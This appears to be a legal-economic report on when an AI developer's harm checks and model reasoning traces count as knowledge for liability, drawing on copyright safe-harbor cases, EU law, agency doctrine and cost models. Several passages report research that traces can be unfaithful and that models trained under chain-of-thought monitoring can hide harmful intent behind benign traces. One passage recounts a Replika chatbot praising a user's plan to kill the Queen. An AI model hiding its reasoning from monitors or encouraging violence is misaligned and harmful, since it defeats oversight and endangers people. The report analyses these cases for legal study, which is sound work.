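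Vimeo won on all 281 videos in the Second Circuit's *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025). To prove red-flag knowledge, the record companies had to show that an ordinary person who knew what Vimeo's employees knew would have found it obvious that the music was under copyright, that the user had no license, and that the use was not fair use (copying that the law allows without permission). Proof that an employee had watched an entire video set to a famous song was not enough. Judge Leval pointed out that copyright professors had filed briefs on both sides of a recent Supreme Court case about fair use, so Vimeo's untrained staff could hardly be expected to recognize it. If the record companies had shown that an employee was an expert in music and copyright, the court would have asked what was obvious to an expert. A company can therefore increase its exposure to liability by having experts review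 its videos.

Vimeo also used software to find uploads with the titles of current films or the length of a television episode, and employees reviewed the results. The court did not count this against Vimeo. It also found that Vimeo's rules against pornography and unoriginal videos did not amount to the "substantial influence" over users that would show a right and ability to control infringement. In 2012, Vimeo had 74 employees and received 43,000 new videos a day, so its staff could have affected only a tiny share of them.

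However, Leval's explanation of the control condition is less encouraging for companies that check a lot. He thought Congress had spared hosts the huge expense of searching for infringement, but had expected more from a host that already paid to monitor and shape its users' posts, because checking for infringement too would cost it little extra. This makes economic sense, but it means that a host that monitors for one purpose can become responsible for monitoring for another. The court left open whether control unrelated to infringement should count. Vimeo kept its safe harbor, but the case took 15 years, as Goldman emphasizes in *512(c) Helps Vimeo Defeat the Record Labels. It Only Took 15 Years*. He thinks the ruling may have added to the confusion about red flags.

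The case closest to an automated harm check is *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2026). Athos owns the rights to many classic Latin American films. YouTube's software computes a digital fingerprint of every uploaded video, and its copyright tools can use these fingerprints to find copies. Athos argued that once it had reported one copy of a film, the software gave YouTube knowledge of all the others.

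The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed. YouTube didn't run the tools automatically on every upload, and copyright owners had to decide what to do with the matches. Even if YouTube had run them on every upload, the court said, a match shows that two videos are alike, not that the second is illegal, because the uploader might have a license or be making fair use of the film. None of the tools analyzed this, so they could produce only lists of possible infringements. Having the software therefore did not make YouTube worse off, but the reasoning favors software that stops short of a conclusion. The court expressly declined to decide what would happen with different technology, so it remains open whether an AI system's prediction that something is illegal could be a red flag.

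### Cox v. Sony

A safe harbor matters only to a company that would otherwise be liable. For decades, appeals courts held that a company was liable for contributory infringement if it knew about someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test in *Cox v. Sony* on March 25, 2026.

Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each giving the internet address of a connection used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings, suspended accounts, and could end a subscriber's service after 13 notices. It cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox claimed that its system had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1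 billion.

An appeals court threw out the damages award but upheld the finding of contributory infringement. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the court relied on evidence that Cox had traced repeated infringement to specific subscribers and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue. Cox's system for handling notices had helped to prove what it knew, even though Cox had not searched for infringers.

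All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Cox's warnings and suspensions now counted in its favor, because they showed that it had discouraged infringement.

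Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have let plaintiffs also argue that a provider aided and abetted infringement. On this view, a court can sometimes infer intent from specific knowledge, for example when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. But Cox knew only which connection was used, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would let providers serve every known infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement", which would leave the safe harbor without a purpose. Thomas answered that the DMCA created defenses and did not itself make anyone liable.

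The ruling greatly reduces the legal risk a company takes on by knowing that its users infringe copyright. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects it to make AI companies, among others, harder to hold liable for what their users do. Some risk remains, especially for hosts. A company can be liable without knowledge, either directly for its own infringement or vicariously for infringement that it profited from and could have controlled. Ochoa therefore expects hosts to keep removing material after notice, because the safe harbor in section 512(c) protects them from these claims too. But that protection still depends partly on what a host knows, so a host that finds an obvious infringement and leaves it up could lose its defense even to claims that don't require knowledge.

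*Cox* is also a copyright ruling. In it, the Supreme Court did not mention its own trademark test, which covers a company that keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. The ruling also does not decide what a developer must do when its chatbot may be about to hurt someone.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union applies a knowledge rule to illegal content in general, including threats, defamation and counterfeit goods. Under Article 6 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a host is not liable for what users store if it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal. To avoid damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. As in section 512(c), a host that learns of illegal content keeps its protection by quickly removing the content or disabling access to it. Article 8 bars governments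 from imposing a general duty to monitor content.

Article 7 of the Digital Services Act addresses the moderator's dilemma by providing that a host does not lose its protection "solely because" it voluntarily investigates, in good faith and diligently, to detect and remove illegal content. American copyright law has no equally clear provision. If this rule had applied to Prodigy, Stratton Oakmont could not have defeated Prodigy's protection merely by pointing to the company's screening software.

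Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it searches for illegal content, but what it finds still counts as knowledge. Suppose a site scans 1,000 posts, correctly identifies ten as illegal, and removes eight. It may be liable for the two it left up. It keeps its protection for the 990 in which it found nothing wrong, unless it learned of a problem some other way. A site that never scanned wouldn't be liable for any of the ten until someone complained. The site that scanned can avoid this liability by removing all ten, which is presumably what the law intends, but a host without the resources to act on what it finds still has a reason not to scan.

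The Court of Justice of the European Union had established much of this under an earlier directive. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), it held that a marketplace loses protection if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over its users' offers, for example by helping to promote them. It also asked whether a diligent business would have recognized the illegality from the facts it had, expressly including facts it uncovered through its own investigation. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the court held that using technology to detect possible copyright infringement does not by itself give a platform an active role. It also held that the platform's knowledge must concern specific illegal content, and that a notice must contain enough information for the platform to recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

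The hosting exemption doesn't cover every kind of claim. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The Court of Justice held that data protection law required the operator to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publication and check that the advertiser was the person described in them. The operator couldn't use the hosting exemption to avoid that duty. A company that doesn't check such advertisements is therefore worse off than one that does, because the law requires the check.

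### Applying these rules to AI

Neither safe harbor would cover most chatbot answers, because both protect the storage of material that users supply. But lawmakers and judges could borrow from them when deciding what an AI developer knows. The distinction between general and specific knowledge applies easily to AI. A red-teaming report resembles YouTube's general awareness that people uploaded television shows, and a reasoning trace about one user resembles an employee watching a specific clip. The reason for requiring specific knowledge also applies in part, since a developer can't withhold a dangerous answer without identifying it. But unlike a host removing individual files, a developer can often act on general knowledge by retraining the model to make all such answers less likely.

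Vimeo's main defense would be weaker in a case about suicide. Its employees couldn't tell whether a song had a license, but it takes no expertise to see the danger when a user describes a plan to commit suicide. Less explicit cases would be harder. The user at the start of this report, who asks about a fatal dose after a breakup, might be in danger or might be writing a novel. A statement in the trace that the user "may" be at risk is closer to a suspicion than to a red flag.

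The rule about repeat infringers has a counterpart in policies for users who repeatedly seek help with violence or fraud. The rule's test is whether a company has a reasonable policy and follows it, so a developer could meet a similar test without proving that it knew nothing. A developer can often connect requests made weeks apart to one account, and it may learn more about the person from the conversations than Cox learned from an internet address. Under Sotomayor's approach, this information would make it easier to infer that the developer had knowingly helped a particular wrongdoer.

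Taking down a pirated film prevents further copying, but withdrawing a chatbot's answer does little good once the user has read it. If a rule protects companies that act promptly once they know of a problem, an AI developer would usually have to act after the check and before the user sees the answer to benefit from it, and may have only seconds to do so. If a monitor reviews conversations an hour later, the company could still suspend an account or contact someone who can help.

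The biggest difference is who supplies the knowledge. Under section 512(c), copyright owners do most of the searching and send the host notices that identify which file to examine. A parent could similarly warn a developer about a child's account, or a victim could report a stalker. But outsiders can't notify a developer about a model's private reasoning, because they don't see it.

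## How a model's reasoning could count as its developer's knowledge

Injured people have often used a company's own files to prove what it knew. In *Operational Agency*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang cite a manufacturer's internal study of the risks of breast implants and Ford's memos weighing the costs of the Pinto's fuel system. People wrote those documents, and others at the company read them. In the painkiller example, the first chatbot wrote that its user might be at risk of self-harm, but no employee had read that sentence by the time the user took the pills. A plaintiff who has to prove knowledge must therefore explain why the sentence should count as something the company knew.

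### Notice

The simplest explanation is that the company had notice, meaning that information about the danger had reached it. A letter from a worried parent would give the company notice even if nobody there opened it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods in the United States, an organization has notice once the information reaches the person handling the transaction, or would have reached them if the organization had exercised due diligence. A court could reason similarly about a model's flags. A company that pays for software to look for suicidal users should presumably make sure that the warnings reach a person or other software able to respond. But the Code's rule covers commercial transactions, and courts hearing injury claims needn't apply it.

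It is also unclear how much information a flag conveys. Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and sends alerts. Mukherjee and Chang describe a man who spent nearly a year in jail after an arrest based on one alert, before prosecutors dropped the charges for lack of evidence. The city's inspector general found that 9.1% of police responses to alerts produced documented evidence of a gun-related offense, a finding the vendor disputes. A federal appeals court questioned whether a single alert could amount to reasonable suspicion, and in 2025 the city agreed that an alert alone does not justify a stop.

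Reasonable suspicion is a much lower standard than knowledge. If one automated alert can't justify stopping a pedestrian, it would be odd to hold that one automated flag gives a company knowledge that a user is suicidal. The comparison is imperfect, because a police stop intrudes on someone's liberty and so requires far more certainty than a company needs to show a user a crisis line number.

Repetition would make the plaintiff's case stronger. Henderson and colleagues think a company may be liable for defamation if it knows its software regularly generates a particular false statement and does nothing about it, but that knowing of a general problem with false statements may not be enough. By the same logic, one sentence of a model's reasoning, written seconds before the answer, is weak evidence of notice. Dozens of flags on one account over a month would be much better evidence, especially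 if staff reviewed them, as plaintiffs have begun to allege. The second company has no flags, so it has notice only of the general danger.

### Imputation

Agency law offers a more direct route. When an agent learns something that matters to the agent's duties, the law generally attributes that knowledge to the principal, the person or company the agent acts for. If a loan officer discovers that a borrower is insolvent, the law treats the bank as knowing it too, even if the officer tells nobody. Employers are also liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, a rule included in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. So if the first chatbot had been a human adviser who noted that a caller might be suicidal and then told the caller the fatal dose, the plaintiff would have little trouble showing that the company knew of the risk.

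A chatbot isn't an agent in this sense, however, because agency is a relationship between two persons in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A model cannot consent or owe loyalty, and the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) discusses a case in which a chatbot encouraged a crime. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." When he said that he planned to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise". Police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook believes that a human who had given these replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since an English court has held that answering "oh goody" to a murder plan is enough to count as encouragement.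 But an accessory must also intend to help and know the facts that make the act a crime, and the law doesn't recognize a program as intending or knowing anything. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for Chail's crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability.

Changing the law to recognize AI agents wouldn't necessarily help the plaintiff, because it's unclear whose agent a chatbot would be. As Krook points out, users delegate tasks to an AI agent while its developer sets limits in the background. A system that books a train ticket is acting for the traveler, so agency law might treat the traveler as knowing the information the system holds. In the painkiller example, the company could then argue that the user knew about a warning in a trace the user never saw.

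Courts can stop companies from using software to avoid liability without calling the software an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about automated screening of job applicants, a federal judge warned that drawing "an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut anti-discrimination law. But the agent in that case was Workday, the company that sold the software. At least under current law, a model's own knowledge cannot be imputed to either company in the example.

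### Collective knowledge

Courts can sometimes treat a corporation as knowing something that none of its employees knows. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

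The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. If one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing a task among many people and should still be responsible for the whole.

AI developers divide their work too. One team may know that traces often mention self-harm, while another knows that nothing stops the answer from going out afterwards. Together they know that the company's chatbot sometimes detects a danger and proceeds anyway, which would be damaging evidence in a negligence case. But to prove that the company knew about a particular user, the plaintiff would have to count that user's trace as part of the company's knowledge, and *Bank of New England* combines only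 what employees know. Mukherjee and Chang argue by analogy that a system's risk logs resemble the internal reports from which courts infer a corporation's state of mind. The analogy is good if somebody at the company received the log, but weaker if nobody opened it.

Other courts have been less willing to combine employees' knowledge. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a jury instruction on collective knowledge in a fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, because jurors could find a guilty state of mind by combining facts that different employees knew innocently.

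Collective knowledge does little to distinguish the two companies in the example. The second company's employees know that some users are suicidal and that the chatbot has no harm check. Combining these facts makes the omission look deliberate to a jury, but it doesn't show what the company knew about the person who sued.

### Constructive knowledge from the system's predictions

Mukherjee and Chang ask what a model's developer should have known rather than what the model knows. They propose a "permeable legal fiction", in which a court examines an AI system somewhat as it would examine a person's conduct, but only to find evidence about the people who built, deployed or used it. The goals a developer gave the system are evidence of intent, its predictions are evidence of foresight, and its safety design is evidence of care. For example, if a developer rewarded a system for getting around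 copyright protections, a court could infer that the developer meant it to infringe. An instruction to maximize engagement regardless of the consequences would more likely show recklessness or negligence.

One of the two sources of foresight in this framework is the training data. A model trained on many documents about privacy law contains what Mukherjee and Chang call "embedded knowledge", and its developer can't claim ignorance of the risks those documents describe. This seems too broad, since a large model has processed accounts of almost every way people get hurt. Mukherjee and Chang concede that courts would have to work out the limits.

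The other is the system's own risk assessments, such as a classifier's confidence scores or a logged warning that an answer may break the rules. A plaintiff can get these in discovery. Mukherjee and Chang cite OpenAI's moderation classifier and Anthropic's Constitutional AI as examples. Constitutional AI is a poor example because it produces its critiques only in training, and a reasoning trace would be a much better one.

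The argument is based on familiar product law. A drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable if its own clinical data predicted it, and courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. The model's predictions then go into a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Jurors normally have to guess at *P*. Suppose instead that a harm check had estimated the chance of an overdose at one in 1,000, and a jury valued the injury at $5 million. *PL* would be $5,000, so the company should have taken any effective precaution that cost less. In practice the calculation would be messier, because a classifier's score measures how well a message fits a category, so a score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily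 mean a 30% chance of harm.

The developer's duty to monitor an AI system's predictions of harm and act on them also grows as the system gets better at making them, much as the law expects more of a surgeon than of a passerby. Mukherjee and Chang would excuse a developer for an unforeseeable harm, which they define narrowly as one where the developer's reasonable inquiry would not have revealed the risk and the AI system did not flag it.

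This definition makes things worse for developers that check. Both companies would have to answer for what a reasonable inquiry would have found, but the first would also have to answer for everything in its traces. But Mukherjee and Chang also write that developers can't call an outcome unforeseeable if their system "was capable of predicting that outcome". Under that test, the second company wouldn't benefit from having a chatbot that doesn't check for harm. An expert witness could give the same conversation to the same model, ask whether the user seemed to be in danger, and show the jury the answer. The duty would then depend on how capable the model is, and few developers would build a less capable one to avoid it. Hindsight would be a problem, though, because an expert who already knows about the overdose can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives an alarming answer.

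One of the cases Mukherjee and Chang rely on, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also helps to close the gap between the two companies' legal positions. Judge Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable after a storm sank the barges they were towing. The tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather warnings, although most of the industry had not yet adopted radios. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer that ignores its own logs is in a weaker position than the tug owner, who never had the warnings. That may be true, but the tug owner still lost, and the case is more direct authority against the second company, which also never installed the equipment, than against the first.

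### Does good safety design make up for a flagged harm?

Mukherjee and Chang answer the worry about incentives by pointing out that the same evidence can protect a developer. A developer in a design-defect case can use a robust safety system to show that the product's benefits outweigh its risks. Documents showing that it followed recognized standards, such as the risk management framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, would strengthen this defense. If a user deliberately defeats good safeguards, most of the liability should move to the user. Mukherjee and Chang also reject the objection that their framework would discourage innovation. They think legal uncertainty and public distrust after well-known failures do more damage than clear standards, and that insurers could offer cheaper coverage to developers with good records. Economic theory supports these claims,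 but nobody has tested them on AI companies.

The defense should work well when a system misses a danger, because the company can show that it looked carefully. It works less well when the system flags a danger but doesn't stop it. Evidence about the overall design shows that the safeguards were reasonable in general, but the jury will want to know why this user got the number after this warning.

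The company's best defense would be to point to the downsides of acting on every similar flag. Suppose that 10,000 people a day ask about fatal doses, that the model writes the same cautious sentence about each of them, and that ten are in danger. Refusing all of them would withhold information from the other 9,990, including nurses and parents deciding what to lock away. A jury might accept that argument. But the chatbot could also have asked a question first, or left out the figure and given a crisis line. These responses would have burdened users very little, so the defense would probably not protect the first company in the painkiller example.

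Good design therefore offsets only part of the burden, and it helps most where stopping the harm would have been expensive. This gives developers a reason to build checks that can intervene, which is desirable. But it also discourages checks that only record, which are often a step towards building ones that intervene. Engineers commonly run a new classifier for a while to measure its mistakes before they let it block anything. If someone is hurt in that period, the company will have a log of warnings that it had decided, for sensible reasons, not to act on.

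### Rules that require a state of mind

Henderson and colleagues also assume that an AI system has no state of mind, but they worry that the law will hold nobody responsible. Claims over speech usually require proof of what the defendant knew or should have known. A public figure suing for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts have generally required more than negligence when words led to a death. One appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for presenting a deadly species as edible. A chatbot can't know that its statement is false, and its developer is usually unaware of the statement, so a claim over it may fail.

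If a developer notices that its model encourages self-harm and writes new training data to correct it, that work may prove that the developer knew what the model could do. Henderson and colleagues fear that developers will respond by not investigating what their models say or why, and by building opaque systems designed "to keep blinders on". Rane similarly concludes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary users can't predict how an AI system will behave, and that the developers who could find out currently have the least incentive to do so.

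This incentive has limits, as Henderson and colleagues acknowledge. Reasonable care is still a defense to negligence, so safety work can pay for itself by reducing liability. And if courts accepted general knowledge as sufficient, or applied willful blindness more broadly, ignorance about a particular user would protect a developer much less.

For defamation by AI, they would drop the state-of-mind requirement and ask only whether the developer had used standard practices to reduce the risk of false statements. If courts applied a similar test to the painkiller example, nobody would need to decide whether the trace was the company's knowledge. The first company would have to defend how its harm check worked, and the second would have to defend not having one. The jury might still see the trace, but as evidence of how well the safeguards performed.

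### Crash optimization

People who study self-driving cars had a similar argument years before chatbots produced reasoning traces. Suppose cargo falls off a truck, and the car behind can avoid it only by swerving into a motorcyclist or an SUV. Most people would probably forgive a human driver who swerved on reflex, whichever one the driver hit. But a manufacturer that programmed its car to compare the two and hit the motorcyclist would have made that choice months earlier. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who wrote about such "crash optimization" in the 2010s, suggested that this would look more like premeditated homicide. A lawsuit over the crash could then be about intent rather than carelessness, with a greater risk of punitive damages.

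Some psychological evidence supports this fear. Rane cites research in which people assigned more blame for intentional actions than for unintentional ones, and more for highly foreseeable harms. But jurors might also give a manufacturer credit for a rule that reduced deaths.

The best-known crashes have not tested the theory, because the cars weren't choosing between victims. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. According to Rane, the car's software did not account for jaywalking. Mukherjee and Chang recount that prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and charged the human safety driver. In 2023 a Cruise car detected and tracked a pedestrian but misclassified the collision, then dragged the person, who was trapped underneath, while pulling over. That failure was closer to a flagged harm, because the software responded wrongly even though the car had detected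 the person.

Unlike crash optimization, which chooses who suffers an injury, a harm check is meant to prevent one. The difference is less clear in the first chatbot's trace, because the remark about pharmacology textbooks follows the warning and seems to justify answering anyway. A jury could see the second chatbot's answer as a mistake and the first's as a decision to accept the danger. The first company would reply that no person made that decision, and could add that the trace may not show how the model reached its answer.

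### Is a reasoning trace good evidence?

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adopts this definition. One common test of faithfulness is to put a hint about the answer into the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes studies in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their traces. So the remark about textbooks may be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway, perhaps because its training strongly favored helpfulness.

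The order of events in a trace can also mislead. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when nine models seemed to have settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two often didn't match, and the most common pattern was that a model kept writing after it had settled. These models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a more extreme result from very small models trained on grade-school mathematics, with the reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in their training but produced no valid traces. The paper cautions that useful reasoning may still have taken place inside them.

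*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites research from 2025 showing that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written reasoning to do the task. A model working out a long chemical synthesis may need to write down the steps. It probably doesn't need to write anything before it repeats a well-known dose, so the trace in the painkiller example is less reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier finding that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, but also that a model can appear faithful while leaving out key factors. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reports that having models refine their reasoning has improved faithfulness only modestly.

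How much the faithfulness of a reasoning trace matters in court depends on what the plaintiff is trying to prove. A claim of recklessness or intent may rely on the trace to show that the system weighed the danger and accepted it, and an unfaithful trace is poor evidence of that. For notice or constructive knowledge, it is enough that the warning existed before the user saw the answer, when other software could still have acted on it, even if the warning had no effect on the answer. The court would also need to know how often such warnings are right. A warning that a user may be at risk is weak evidence if the model writes one whenever someone mentions a breakup. A company that uses a trace to defend itself by showing that its chatbot considered a request carefully has to overcome the same doubts about faithfulness.

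Experts could test a disputed trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends that anyone using traces as evidence of reasoning check whether they represent the model's decision process. It treats a trace as more credible if targeted changes to it reliably change the answer. An expert could delete the sentence about self-harm, run the model a few hundred times, and see whether it still gave the dose. The test would require the exact version of the model, which the developer might have retired before trial. Questioning the chatbot would be a poor substitute. Rane notes that models give persuasive but unreliable explanations of their own behavior, and *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models don't acknowledge the influence of their traces even when it is real.

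A trace that contains no warning is also weak evidence. The same paper cites a 2025 finding that models trained under chain-of-thought monitoring can produce harmless-looking traces while still behaving harmfully. If a developer penalized its model during training for writing that users may be at risk, it might get a chatbot that gives the same dangerous answers without the warnings in its trace. The instructions for that training would be in the company's files, and a plaintiff could request them in discovery.

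## When a harm check raises a developer's expected legal costs

A harm check gives plaintiffs evidence, but it also prevents injuries that could have led to lawsuits. Suppose a chatbot would cause ten injuries in a year, each worth $1 million in court. Its developer can spend $1 million to add a harm check that prevents seven of them. The check flags two of the other three without stopping them, as in the first company's painkiller conversation, and misses the third.

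Society bears $10 million of harm without the check. The check costs $1 million and reduces the harm to $3 million, so it saves society $6 million overall. The amount the developer pays depends on the liability rule.

| Liability rule | Developer's cost without the check | Developer's cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $4 million |
| Negligence, with an enforced duty to check | $10 million | $1 million |
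| Pure knowledge rule | $0 | $3 million |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for every injury, so its costs are the same as society's. Under negligence, a developer that doesn't check has failed to take reasonable care and pays for all ten injuries, while one that does check has met its duty and pays only for the check. Under a pure knowledge rule, the developer pays only for injuries it knew were likely. If it doesn't check, it knows of none and pays nothing. If it does, it pays for the check and the two flagged injuries. Only this rule discourages the developer from preventing $7 million of harm.

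The last row assumes that the court treats a flag as the company's knowledge and does not find willful blindness. Few injury claims work like this, but some proposals for internet law are similar. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) describes proposals to deny Section 230 protection to services that knowingly leave unlawful content up, and notes that such rules don't make services screen everything their users post. Not requiring screening spares small sites a large expense, but it also means that the developer in the last row pays nothing if it doesn't check for harm.

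The negligence row depends on what courts can find out. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021), which models how liability affects a social media platform's moderation, points out that to decide whether the platform was negligent, a regulator has to monitor its effort. It is fairly easy to tell whether a chatbot has a harm check at all, but much harder to tell whether the check is good enough.

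Plaintiffs also have to prove that the missing check would have prevented their injuries. In the example, it would have prevented seven in ten. If nobody can tell which seven, each plaintiff can show that the check would probably have helped, so all ten win. If it would have prevented only four in ten, none could show this. Under the ordinary standard of proof, the developer would then owe nothing, even though the check would still have been worth building.

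*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) says that courts often relax the standard in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it.

### When plaintiffs sometimes win without a flag

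Real cases usually fall between these rules. A flag helps the plaintiff, but plaintiffs can also win without one. Suppose they win 90% of the cases in which a check flagged the danger, and a share *r* of the others. Economists compare such risks by their expected cost, which is the payment multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of paying $100,000 has an expected cost of $10,000.

Without the check, the developer faces ten cases with no flags, at an expected cost of 10*r* million dollars. With the check, it expects to pay $1 million for the check itself, $1.8 million for the two flagged injuries (90% of $2 million), and *r* million dollars for the one injury the check missed, a total of 2.8 + *r* million dollars. The check saves the developer money if 10*r* is greater than 2.8 + *r*, or when *r* is above about 31%.

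If plaintiffs win one in five cases without a flag, the developer expects to pay $2 million without the check and $3 million with it. Skipping the check saves it $1 million, but seven more people get hurt. If plaintiffs win half of the cases without a flag, the developer expects to pay $5 million without the check and $3.3 million with it. The 90% win rate for flagged cases may be too high, since a court might not treat a model's reasoning as the company's knowledge. If plaintiffs won only half of the flagged cases, checking would save the developer money once they won more than about 22% of the cases without a flag.

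The threshold is much more sensitive to how often the check stops what it flags. In the example, the check flags nine of the ten dangers and stops seven. The next table varies only the number stopped, keeping the nine flags, the 90% win rate and the $1 million price.

| Flagged dangers that the check stops | Developer's expected cost with the check ($ millions) | The check pays if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|
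| 9 of 9 | 1 + *r* | 11% |
| 7 of 9 | 2.8 + *r* | 31% |
| 4 of 9 | 5.5 + *r* | 61% |
| 0 of 9 | 9.1 + *r* | Never |

A check that stops four dangers prevents $4 million of harm for $1 million, but the developer loses money on it unless plaintiffs win most of the cases in which no flag was raised. A check that stops nothing, such as a classifier still being tested, can't save the developer more in liability than it costs at any value of *r*. Improving detection alone can also raise the developer's expected costs. If the original check also flagged the tenth danger but still stopped only seven, the threshold would rise from 31% to 37%.

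Punitive damages could further raise the developer's expected cost with the check. Courts can award them for recklessness, and a flag the company did not act on may help prove it. If plaintiffs who won flagged cases received an average of $2 million in punitive damages on top of their $1 million, the expected cost with the check would be 6.4 + *r*, and the threshold would be 71%. If the average were above about $3.4 million, the check would never save the developer money.

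But juries can also punish a company for not checking. If plaintiffs who beat a developer with no check received an extra $500,000 on average, the threshold would fall from 71% to about 46%. The effect of punitive damages therefore depends on whether jurors are angrier at a company that failed to act on a warning or at one that never checked. Experiments with mock jurors offer some evidence on this.

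### Do liability rules reward learning about risk?

The economic theory of accidents usually begins with an injurer who already knows the risks. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause losses of 100. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Moderate care is best for society because care and expected losses then total 13, compared with 15 for no care and 14 for high care. Under strict liability, the injurer bears this total and so chooses moderate care. With no liability, the injurer takes no care. A developer that runs no checks under a pure knowledge rule is in the same position as an injurer with no liability.

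*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) considers injurers who don't know how much harm they might cause but can find out. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's result that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, particularly whether courts judge only the care injurers took or also their decision to stay uninformed.

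Suppose a new chatbot feature has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will cause $10 million of harm unless the developer spends $3 million on a fix. A $500,000 study would determine whether the feature is dangerous. Without the study, the expected harm is $2 million, so the $3 million fix isn't worth buying. With the study, the developer spends $500,000 and then, one time in five, another $3 million. That averages $1.1 million, which is less than the $2 million of expected harm, so the study is worthwhile.

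Under strict liability, the developer would do the study, because it would otherwise expect to pay $2 million. Under a negligence rule that asks only whether the developer acted reasonably given what it knew, it would skip the study. Without the results, it would be reasonable not to buy the fix, so the developer would pay nothing. If the court also asks whether a reasonable developer would have done the study, a developer that skips it would again expect to pay $2 million. Negligence law therefore encourages developers to look for danger only if courts treat the failure to look as negligence in itself, as the court did with the missing radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

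A negligence rule can also make the reward for learning about risk too large. Bajtelsmit and Thistle credit a 1992 paper by Kaplow and Shavell with the argument that injurers who meet the standard of care avoid all liability and so gain more from information than society does. Similarly, in the first table, the check saves the developer $9 million under negligence but saves society only $6 million, because the developer no longer pays for the three injuries that still happen.

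Strict liability has a disadvantage of its own when a risk is new. Teitelbaum and coauthors model people who don't know that a product can cause a certain injury. They argue that negligence has an important advantage in this situation because courts have to state what due care requires, so everyone else learns of the danger. For example, if a court ruled that reasonable developers check for signs of suicidal intent, other developers would learn of that risk. A strict liability judgment could order one company to pay without stating what due care requires.

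*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who asks an AI system for a recommendation and can then pay to verify it. The developer can invest in the system's accuracy, but the doctor can't see how much it has invested. If the doctor is liable for harm to patients, the doctor has the right incentive to verify the recommendation, but the developer has no reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor has less reason to verify.

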